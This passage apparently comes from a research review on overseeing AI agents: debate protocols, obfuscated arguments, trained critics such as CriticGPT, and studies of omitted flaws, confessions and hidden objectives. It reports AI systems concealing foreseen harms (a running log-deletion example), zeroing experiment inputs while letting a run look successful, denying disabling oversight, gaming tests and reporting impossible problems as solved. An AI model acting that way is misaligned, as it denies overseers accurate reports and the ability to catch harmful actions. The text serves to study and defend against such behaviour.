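These difficulties would matter less if telling the truth gave a debater an advantage over an equally capable liar. Irving and colleagues show that it does under ideal conditions, with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some 20-digit number. The judge can't count them, but can require Alice to state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also determines her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is also wrong, and her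 opponent, Bob, identifies a wrong one. Alice then divides that half the same way. After fewer than seventy rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

They generalise this into a theorem. With perfect play, debate lets a judge of modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that takes an astronomical amount of time. However, Bob must know which of Alice's figures is wrong, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later makes the same assumption in its results on how little work the judge needs to do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that no AI, however capable it becomes, is likely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and argues that the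 theory should centre on learning.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a setting in which an honest debater with limited computing power has a provable advantage. The agent writes out every step of its work, the critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than it takes to do the task once, even if its opponent uses far more. For example, an AI might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, deciding for each study whether its methods have clear flaws. A person would only have to check the one decision the critic disputes.

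The written record may be impossibly long, though. An agent might reach its answer in 1,000 steps that it understands but people don't, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain, so the complete explanation would have a million steps. If the critic picks one of the agent's steps and the agent explains only that one, the record needs only 2,000 steps. This fails if the critic doesn't know which step to pick.

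### Arguments with an error that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano encountered this failure when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update* (2020), they described what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. He picks a number X and argues that no factor is below X and none is above it. The honest debater can show by a standard test that RSA-2048 is not prime, so she knows that one of his two claims is false. But she can't reliably say which one, because if she could, she could find the factors.

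Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more troubled by the physics questions in their experiments, such as one about a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument they could not tell apart from an honest one.

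Their recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues for this claim and uses it to support the answer, then repeats the process, without needing to know which of his claims are false. Eventually he is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

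Suppose such an argument has a hundred steps and one error. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical, and a dishonest critic could also claim that it contains an error somewhere. In recursive debate, the critic must guess the right part at every level. With three levels and ten parts per level, it finds the error once in a thousand debates. At the safe reward of 0.6 used above, the penalty would have to exceed 399 to deter the agent.

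Barnes and Christiano connect this to foreseen consequences. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, they want it to tell people what those consequences are. They had hoped debate could draw out anything a model knew, as long as a person could follow each step of some argument for it. But an expert can have good reason to be 90% confident in a conclusion without being able to give a layperson an argument that justifies the same confidence. The expert's confidence may rest on experience with many similar cases.

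Obfuscation is a smaller problem for the audit than for many other harms. If the agent defends the deletion with a hundred claims about who uses the logs, a critic with the auditors' notice can quote it instead of searching for the false claim. Obfuscation would matter more if the critic recognised from many similar cases that the deletion was dangerous but could not briefly explain why.

### The prover-estimator answer

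*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the error. The agent, as the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The critic, as the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The agent then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces the critic's estimate. The agent gains reward by correctly predicting the direction of the critic's errors.

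Suppose an argument consists of ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The critic can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The agent can only choose a claim at random, so it will most likely choose a true one, for which the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the agent does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the agent earns very little. Similarly, in code review, the critic could doubt a complicated program without finding the bug, and the agent would have to provide enough tests to show that the program works.

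Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that a dishonest prover loses on average to some estimator with comparable computing power. Their proof builds this estimator from repeated calls to the prover's strategy, so the estimator is in effect a critic made from many runs of a copy of the agent.

The estimator could be much larger than "comparable" suggests, however, because the bound on its size includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of claims into which the prover divides each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The construction also uses the true answers, which developers don't have. It proves that a good estimator exists, but developers would still have to find it through training.

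The honest prover's guarantee mainly requires that the prover can answer every question its argument raises and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the studies on a drug support it. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument in which a hundred steps must all be correct, ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug argument and a million for the hundred-step argument.

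If the agent has only an unstable argument, the protocol leads to rejection even when the argument is correct, because it can't distinguish that argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. Their guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The researchers have not yet tested the protocol on language models, and they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that a debater can answer honestly and follow the rules but still use the exchange to disclose information it shouldn't.

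In the log example, a critic that hasn't seen the auditors' notice could give a low probability to the claim that nobody will need the older logs. The overseer would then reject the deletion unless the agent could show that the claim was true. But the overseer would not learn about the audit, and the critic would earn nothing extra for naming it. The protocol rewards accurate doubts about an action's safety, and those doubts may be enough to stop a harmful action without revealing what the agent foresaw.

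## What model critics find, and the flaws they know of but do not state

A critic can help the overseer only with the flaws it states. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI tried to measure what critics leave out, using models much weaker than today's. Their critic helped people find more flaws, but it also seemed to detect some that it did not describe.

### One model as author and critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked mainly with summaries. Their model read a passage, such as a news article or short story, and a question about one aspect of it, then answered with a summary of up to a paragraph. Contractors wrote example summaries, critiqued the model's summaries, marked whether each one had a flaw, and judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. The researchers trained the model to imitate all these responses,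 without using rewards, so the critic learned to write what a contractor might have written.

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and to criticise them, and gave it the whole passage for both tasks. They therefore expected the critic to know about any mistake the writer knew about. But most flaws in the summaries were probably ordinary errors and omissions, because the model had no obvious reason to hide anything.

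The researchers then asked contractors to list as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries that the model itself had written, the critiques raised the share in which contractors found any flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often a missing detail, but contractors also found more of the serious ones.

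Contractors found more flaws when they were given more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and they took about six minutes in each case.

### Summaries written to mislead

People shown a list of criticisms may accept some bad ones, which would also raise the number they report. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and record what it was. Other contractors found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of these summaries considered 73% of the criticisms valid when the contractors worked alone and 71% when they had help. So the help led to more valid criticisms without making the average criticism noticeably worse.

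The people who wrote these summaries knew about the flaw and tried to hide it, so the summaries are closer to a concealed consequence than ordinary mistakes are. But the critic did not share weights with these human writers. It also had the passage, which contained everything needed to expose the flaw. This is like the critic in the log example already having the auditors' notice.

Even so, people with help missed the intended flaw more than half the time. In the earlier reward example, a 45% chance of exposure would be just enough to deter an agent whose only penalty is losing its reward, but a 27% chance would not be. If false flaws were reported in one out of ten safe actions, even 45% would not be enough.

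### Larger models as authors and critics

A more capable model makes a better critic, but its own work is harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability to see which effect was stronger. The share of summaries in which contractors found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Even among summaries with a known flaw, the flaws of stronger models were harder for a critic to describe.

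Yet the stronger models were also more likely to write a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so their critiquing improved faster than their writing. People still wrote clearly better critiques than the best model. On simple artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the advantage of larger models was less consistent.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental. They also did not know whether it would continue if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, as the two-copy proposal requires. An author rewarded for summaries in which nobody finds flaws might get better at hiding flaws faster than the critic gets better at finding them.

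### How to measure what a critique leaves out

To find out whether the critic was leaving out flaws it could detect, the researchers compared three abilities of the same model. As a generator, it writes an answer. As a discriminator, it gives a verdict on whether an answer has a flaw, in the form of a probability. As a critic, it describes a flaw in words. They put all three on one scale by measuring how good the model's answers are when one uses each ability to choose among them:

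- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the model writes two answers and the researchers keep the one that its verdict rates as less likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious critique.

The difference D − G measures how well the model can tell good answers from bad ones, and C − G measures how much its critiques help a person do so. A positive discriminator-critique gap, D − C, means that the model's verdicts lead to better choices than its critiques do, which suggests that it detects flaws it doesn't explain.

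Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, and each answer has an even chance of being sound. On average, both answers will be sound for 25 questions, both will be flawed for 25, and only one will be sound for 50. The method of choosing between the answers matters only for these 50. Suppose the verdict detects the flaw in 40 of them, but the critique describes it in only 20. If a coin toss decides the rest, choosing by the verdict gives 45 sound answers on average, and choosing by the critique gives 35.

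| Method | Sound answers where both are sound | Sound answers where one is sound | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (G) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Choice by verdict (D) | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Choice by critique (C) | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The gap between D and C is 10 points, but the model described only 20 of the 40 flaws it detected. The gap can therefore be small even when the critic leaves many detected flaws unstated. This calculation assumes that the model never objects to a sound answer. In practice it does, so one can't work out the share of unstated flaws from the gap alone.

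### Whether the gap shrinks with size

The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model has to make a formula true, but negative for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text. For summaries, it stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on the multiple-choice questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether one could close the gap in general.

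A negative gap is possible because a person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checks each critique. The model can suggest a flaw it isn't sure about, and the check removes the suggestion if it is wrong, but no similar check removes a wrong verdict.

One explanation for a positive gap is that the critic had only one attempt per answer and happened to mention something else. The researchers tested this for summaries by showing people eight critiques of each answer. People's choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the model's verdicts. In another test, the model was better at telling honest summaries from the deliberately misleading ones when it judged them directly than when it generated many critiques and used its own rating of the best one. Generating more critiques helped, but performance seemed to level off below that of direct judgment.

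Another explanation is that the model reaches its verdict without finding a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this contractor tends to make mistakes. It would then rightly give the summary a low score. Similarly, a critic might give the log proposal a low rating because overseers often reject proposals to delete things, even if it has no information about the audit. The gap is therefore an uncertain measure of hidden knowledge, since it also includes hunches that the model couldn't turn into a specific criticism.

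Critiques should do better than verdicts when people don't know about a flaw but could confirm it once it is described. Suppose programmers don't know about a common security hole. If they label code as safe or unsafe, a model that learns from their labels will call code safe even when it has this hole. But a critic could describe the hole, and the programmers could confirm that it exists. The audit could work the same way. An overseer who never thinks about audits would label the deletion safe, but would change their mind after reading a critique that quotes the notice.

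### Training a critic on planted bugs

The 2022 critic received no reward for finding flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) added such a reward in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed short pieces of mostly Python code from ChatGPT's training data. It started from the same saved weights as the ChatGPT models in the study but then received different training, so it was closely related to the model that wrote the code, though not an exact copy.

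Most of the training used bugs that contractors had planted in code written by ChatGPT. A contractor inserted a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that this model scored highly.

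Raters knew what a good critique should mention because the researchers had planted the bugs. With unaltered code, raters agreed less often, and a critic trained only on such code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests. This is a problem for concealed consequences, because an overseer who doesn't know about a harm can't tell that a critique has left it out. Developers could build training tasks around harms they know about, for example by placing an auditors' notice among the files, but they would still have to find out whether the critic also reports harms that nobody planted.

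CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they lacked knowledge of particular code libraries and some bugs were hard. Reward training helped a good deal. The researchers roughly estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about thirty times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT.

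The model that wrote the original code did not know about the planted bugs, because people added them afterwards. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. ChatGPT is closely related to CriticGPT, but the researchers did not test whether ChatGPT had noticed any of these errors while writing the code.

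### Finding more bugs and inventing more bugs

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than the human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating many critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest value of

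score + w × number of passages criticised,

where the score comes from the model that predicts human rankings, and w is a number that the researchers set. Suppose a critique with two points scores 1.0 and one with five points scores 0.7. If w is 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. If w is 0.2, the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. A developer can thus choose between a cautious critic and a thorough one without training it again. The researchers did not know which setting would work best for training an agent.

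Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and sometimes added their own. Their critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own. At the same level of completeness, they made fewer false claims than the model alone did at any setting. If an agent loses reward whenever the critic persuades the overseer of a false flaw, pairing the critic with a person would make honest work more worthwhile for the agent.

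CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which contained no code. When it claimed to have found a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, other contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the flawless-rated answers they reviewed. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had claimed a problem. Even among those answers, most of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating.

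### A reviewer in daily use

OpenAI has since applied the idea to whole software projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated code review as one of several checks, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. The review is meant to catch severe bugs that a model introduces by accident or on purpose, which includes flaws the model knows about.

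In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that the reviewer examines every pull request inside OpenAI. The reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes the code, so OpenAI is using one model in both roles on a large scale. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. It did much better when it could read the whole repository instead of only the proposed change, which fits the earlier point about harms that depend on local facts.

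Positive reactions show that developers found the comments useful, but not how many flaws the reviewer failed to mention or whether the model knew of any of them when it wrote the code. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models could learn to game its checks.

### A reward for the verdict alone

A program can check some of a critic's claims about computer code, so developers can train the critic without human ratings of its critiques. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a programming problem and a proposed solution. The model wrote a critique that ended in a verdict of true or false. It received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the solution's test results, and 0 otherwise. The solutions came from a different model, and their flaws were ordinary mistakes.

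Under this rule, the critic gets the same reward for a vague critique with the right verdict as for one that explains the bug. The rule trains the discriminator directly and improves the critique only if writing a good critique helps the model reach the right verdict.

The training did make the model a better programmer. When critique tasks made up 20% of the training data and ordinary programming problems made up the rest, the smaller of the researchers' two models solved 59.0% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It solved 56.6% after training on programming problems alone and 54.2% before either kind of training. Training on critique tasks alone led to a slightly lower average score over several tests than training on programming problems alone.

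But the model's critiques of its own finished work did not improve results on LiveCodeBench. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem and criticised each solution 64 times, and the researchers chose the solution that received the most verdicts of "true". Author and critic had exactly the same weights, and the critic saw only the problem and the finished solution.

This test resembles the measurement of D − G, with ten answers instead of two, and suggests that the difference was close to zero. A critic in this position isn't withholding much, because even its verdicts don't help to pick out the sound answers. Ruan and colleagues think the training works by making the model more careful while it reasons towards a solution, and that the model loses this advantage when it judges the final answer without the reasoning. Most of the solutions may also have failed in ways the model couldn't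 recognise, however often it checked them. In either case, running a critic many more times is not a reliable way to find more flaws.

Self-play debate also uses the same model as author and critic. But the small accuracy gain from debate training mentioned earlier doesn't show how much a debater leaves unsaid, because a judge can reach the right answer without hearing everything the debater knows.

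### Naming a flaw and approving the work anyway

Newer models sometimes describe a flaw correctly and then give the wrong verdict, the opposite of the 2022 gap. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this on research designs in *Tampered ML*. They took descriptions of experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and had a language model plant one flaw in each, such as a comparison that gives one method an unfair advantage. This typically changed about 2% of the text. Other models then saw the original and altered designs side by side and had to choose the sounder one.

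Each of the 1,858 pairs appeared twice, with the designs in opposite orders, and a model got credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would get credit for 25% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got credit for 77.9%, and many other models did much worse. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, so models would probably do better on a random selection of such flaws. Human experts confirmed most of the flaws in a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid.

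A critic in the two-copy proposal usually sees a single action, with no sound version to compare it with. All the models did worse when they rated each design separately, on a scale from 0 to 100, than when they compared designs directly. Opus 5's separate ratings were higher for the original in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Ebadian and colleagues also looked at cases where a model chose correctly when the two designs appeared in one order but not in the other. In these cases, the more capable models named the planted flaw in more than 86% of their explanations for the correct choice. They could therefore recognise and state the flaw, yet they preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed. For example, one design left out failed cases when calculating a success rate. A model called this a red flag in one order and praised it in the other for isolating the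 effect of interest.

In many of the wrong choices, the model mentioned the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or accepted the justification included in the flawed design. It might also prefer the flawed design for being more detailed. An agent could exploit all these weaknesses by describing a harmful action as routine and justifying it carefully. An overseer who reads the critic's full explanation may learn about a problem that the final rating does not reflect.

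The instructions to the model mattered too. For 896 of the harder pairs, the researchers told two models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that one of the designs contained a flaw. Both did better, and they improved further when told what kind of flaw it was. Giving the models separate reviews of both designs, with the problems sorted by severity, also helped, even without telling them that one design had been altered. These results support the proposal's choice to ask the critic for flaws instead of an overall opinion. They also suggest that a critic will do better if it is told to look for consequences that might concern an auditor.

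The model that planted each flaw was instructed to, so in a sense it knew about the flaw. But the benchmark does not pair each model with a copy of itself. Ebadian and colleagues leave open whether models judge their own designs as reliably as those of others.

### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A model can also respond to an error that it never points out. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into this reasoning on school math problems and let the model continue. In one case, the written reasoning carried the mistake through to a result of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

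For three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, this happened in 55% to 78% of the problems, and the models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its reasoning in 42.7% of the same problems and reached the right answer without a visible correction in 20.1%.

The models might have silently corrected the reasoning because they remembered the answers from training, or because they ignored it and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations. Silent correction still occurred with new, unpublished problems. It also occurred when they hid the original question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning, and when they made the model begin its answer by referring to that reasoning.

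In these experiments, a single instance continued from a text that contained someone else's mistake, with no separate critic. The mistake was an arithmetic slip, not a consequence the model had foreseen. But the results are still relevant to giving a critic the agent's written reasoning. A critic that read the reasoning in the example would find $20 and no sign that the model had reason to doubt it. The agent's reasoning about the logs could leave out the audit in the same way, even if the audit affected what the agent did next.

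Silent correction was rare when the models made their own mistakes. In ordinary runs on the same kind of problem, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong result 17.5% of the time, and its final answer was correct in only about one in nine of those cases. An inserted mistake may be easier to detect because it doesn't fit what the model would have written.

The researchers also looked for a trace of the correction inside the models. They averaged the activations from runs in which a model had silently corrected an inserted mistake, then subtracted the average activations from ordinary runs. They added this difference to the model's activations while it looked for errors in other solutions. On one test, all the models located about 5% more of the errors with the difference added, and did worse with it subtracted. Adding it sometimes also led a model to object to correct solutions,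 much as CriticGPT invented more false bugs when it found more real ones.

This suggests that developers might be able to draw out more of what a model detects by changing its activations, without further training, though the gain so far is small. Phan and colleagues derived the difference from simple arithmetic and suspect that it transfers only weakly to harder problems, where the model's errors come from missing knowledge. They did not test it on the consequences of actions.

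## Tests in which the model already knew of the problem

In most of those experiments, the flaws were either ordinary mistakes or had been planted by a person or another model. To find out whether a critic reveals what an agent foresaw, researchers need separate evidence that the agent knew of the problem. A few studies have such evidence, but most of them question the agent itself rather than a copy.

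### Evidence that a model knew

The most direct evidence is the model's written reasoning. If the agent writes that the auditors will want the logs but leaves this out of its message to the overseer, anyone with both texts can see the omission. But a model can act on something it never writes down, as the silently corrected arithmetic showed, so reasoning that doesn't mention the audit is weak evidence that the agent was unaware of it. A mention doesn't prove that the agent expected harm either, because it may have considered the audit and decided that it didn't matter.

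Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether it knew of the problem. Anthropic describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined an AI experiment by replacing some of its inputs with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. An admission is convincing if a record of the model's actions confirms it. Otherwise, the model may have noticed the problem only because of the question, or may be agreeing to something false. Denials are even less informative. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied its malicious actions, such as disabling oversight, when asked about them.

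A third method is to give the model the knowledge, either in its instructions or through training. The researchers then know what information the model had, but not whether it used that information when it acted. A model trained on examples of a behaviour may also learn the behaviour without being able to describe it.

Finally, researchers can look for a pattern in the model's activations that appears whenever the behavior in question occurs. This method doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but the same pattern often appears in unrelated situations, and a person has to work out what it means.

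### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) compared models' reasoning with their answers. They wrote 4,623 requests for recommendations, each based on a faulty premise. In one, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and wants it to support "my weight and the plates I'm using", but doesn't say how much that is. Three language models judged whether each response had recognised the fault.

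Seven of the eleven models they tested also returned their reasoning. For these, Chen and colleagues calculated a critique suppression rate:

suppression rate = (cases where the reasoning detects the fault and the answer does not) / (all cases where the reasoning detects the fault).

The answer omitted the problem in 6,625 (26.9%) of the cases where the reasoning had detected it. This rate ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it varied much more with the type of fault. It was 73.2% for requests that lacked necessary information, 22.7% for contradictory requests, 19.2% for requests that were unsafe or beyond the system's powers, and 12.5% for requests that depended on unavailable information.

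The suppression rate shows that models often leave out problems they have already put into words. It isn't a rate of deception, because nobody had told the models to hide anything and many of the omissions may have been harmless. For example, one of the two benches had a documented limit of 600 pounds, so a model could reasonably recommend it without asking for the user's weight. A critic with access to the reasoning could report the omitted problems without rediscovering them.

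The gap between reasoning and answers was larger when the models reasoned at length. In the tenth of each model's responses with the shortest reasoning, the model identified the fault in its reasoning 69% of the time and in its answer 56% of the time. In the tenth with the longest reasoning, the figures were 70% and 39%. But the responses had a maximum length, so some of the longest reasoning may have left little room for an answer.

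### Impossible problems reported as solved

A model can also mention in its answer that a problem is flawed and still report success. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other differed in a single value or assumption that made it physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed the answers. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

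In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, calculated the lift and answered "solved". Sonnet 5, an older Anthropic model, took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

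GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Opus 5 rejected 23. Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, Sonnet 5 only 3 and Haiku 4.5 only 2.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed 12 times to reject a flawed problem. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and in 11 the model had answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer would learn this by reading the whole reply, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In 5 of the 11 replies, the correction appeared nowhere in the structured part of the answer. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, but in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

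These models therefore misreported the status of a problem without concealing the flaw. The evidence is also limited because eight of the 12 failures involved the same type of beam problem, and because AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw, with no human checking their decisions.

Yang and Wang tested a warning on nine of the pairs. It told the models to check the problem for missing, contradictory or impossible data and offered the status "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", with space for an explanation. Every model that had missed a flaw now rejected more of the impossible problems, but five models also rejected more valid ones. The researchers later tested the new answer format without the instruction to check, on four Anthropic models:

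| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original format | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" format | Valid problems solved, original format | Valid problems solved, "flawed" format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

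Opus 5 rejected 12 problems here but between 23 and 29 in three earlier runs with the original format, which shows how unstable such figures can be. Even so, the new format greatly increased rejections for three of the four models. This suggests that designers should give a critic an explicit place to report a flaw, and that an automated overseer shouldn't rely on a one-word verdict. The study didn't use a second instance, though, so it doesn't show whether a copy would have reported the flaw more clearly.

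### Rewarding the agent for a confession

The agent itself is the most obvious source of information about what it foresaw. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's method for asking it. After the model finishes a task, it is asked to write a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did so, and any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting bad behaviour doesn't reduce the reward for the original task.

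This avoids the conflict between approval and disclosure. Suppose the rewards are still 1 for deleting the logs without mentioning the audit and 0.6 for cheaper storage, and an honest confession adds h. The agent now gets 1 + h for deleting the logs and confessing, and 0.6 + h for the cheaper storage. It has a reason to confess, but deleting the logs still earns it more. If developers lowered the agent's reward after a confession, it would again have a reason to hide the audit.

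Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing code that works and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking the tests earns more on average. Even if it could also trick the confession's judge half the time, it would do better to confess honestly whenever that has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge. This should often be true, because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how.

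In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge's accuracy at detecting such failures fell during training. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to almost 100%. Once the model confessed to the false count, the judge could easily check it.

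The models were more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. This is encouraging for getting agents to disclose consequences they foresaw. But confessing carried no penalty in this training, whereas an agent that wants its proposal to go ahead has a reason not to tell an overseer who can still stop it. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may not confess to problems that nobody thought to ask about.

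Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool without being asked when it covertly misbehaved. This reduced undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

### Questioning a copy about the agent's instructions

Li and colleagues questioned both the agent and a copy given extra training. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second one that it was told to keep secret. For example, it had to book flights for a group of visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though this cost much more. Afterward, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. The model without the extra training always denied having one.

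They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then truthfully reported whether its answer was correct. None of the exchanges involved secret objectives. After this training, the model almost always admitted to having a secret objective when it had one, and very rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training didn't make the agent less likely to carry out the secret task.

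In another version, the original GPT-4.1 did the task and only the copy had the honesty training. The researchers questioned the copy about the agent's conversation, which contained the secret instructions. The copy was slightly worse than the trained agent at detecting a hidden objective and had more trouble giving its details. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent secondary objective it could report instead of the real one. It still did much better than the untrained model.

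Of these experiments, this is the closest to the two-copy proposal, because the researchers knew what the agent had been told and a copy with different training revealed it. But the copy could read the secret in the conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether it could infer something from the agent's action. The copy was also trained to answer questions honestly and received no reward for finding flaws. To answer honestly, it had to disobey the instruction to keep the secret. The training made the model less obedient to such instructions in general (compliance fell from 72% to 61% in a separate test), which may explain part of the result.

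In one variation, Li and colleagues trained the model to admit false answers that they had placed in the conversation, without also training it to produce such answers itself. The model later revealed no details of its secret objectives. Training a critic on bugs that people have planted could have a similar weakness, but the two kinds of training differ enough that this is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also used hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. When they trained it to give the correct verdict on its answers, contrary to what it believed, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. Much of the improvement returned when they trained the model to report its mistaken belief instead. An overseer who rewards a critic for agreeing with them may therefore not be teaching it to report what it knows.

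### Objectives put in by training

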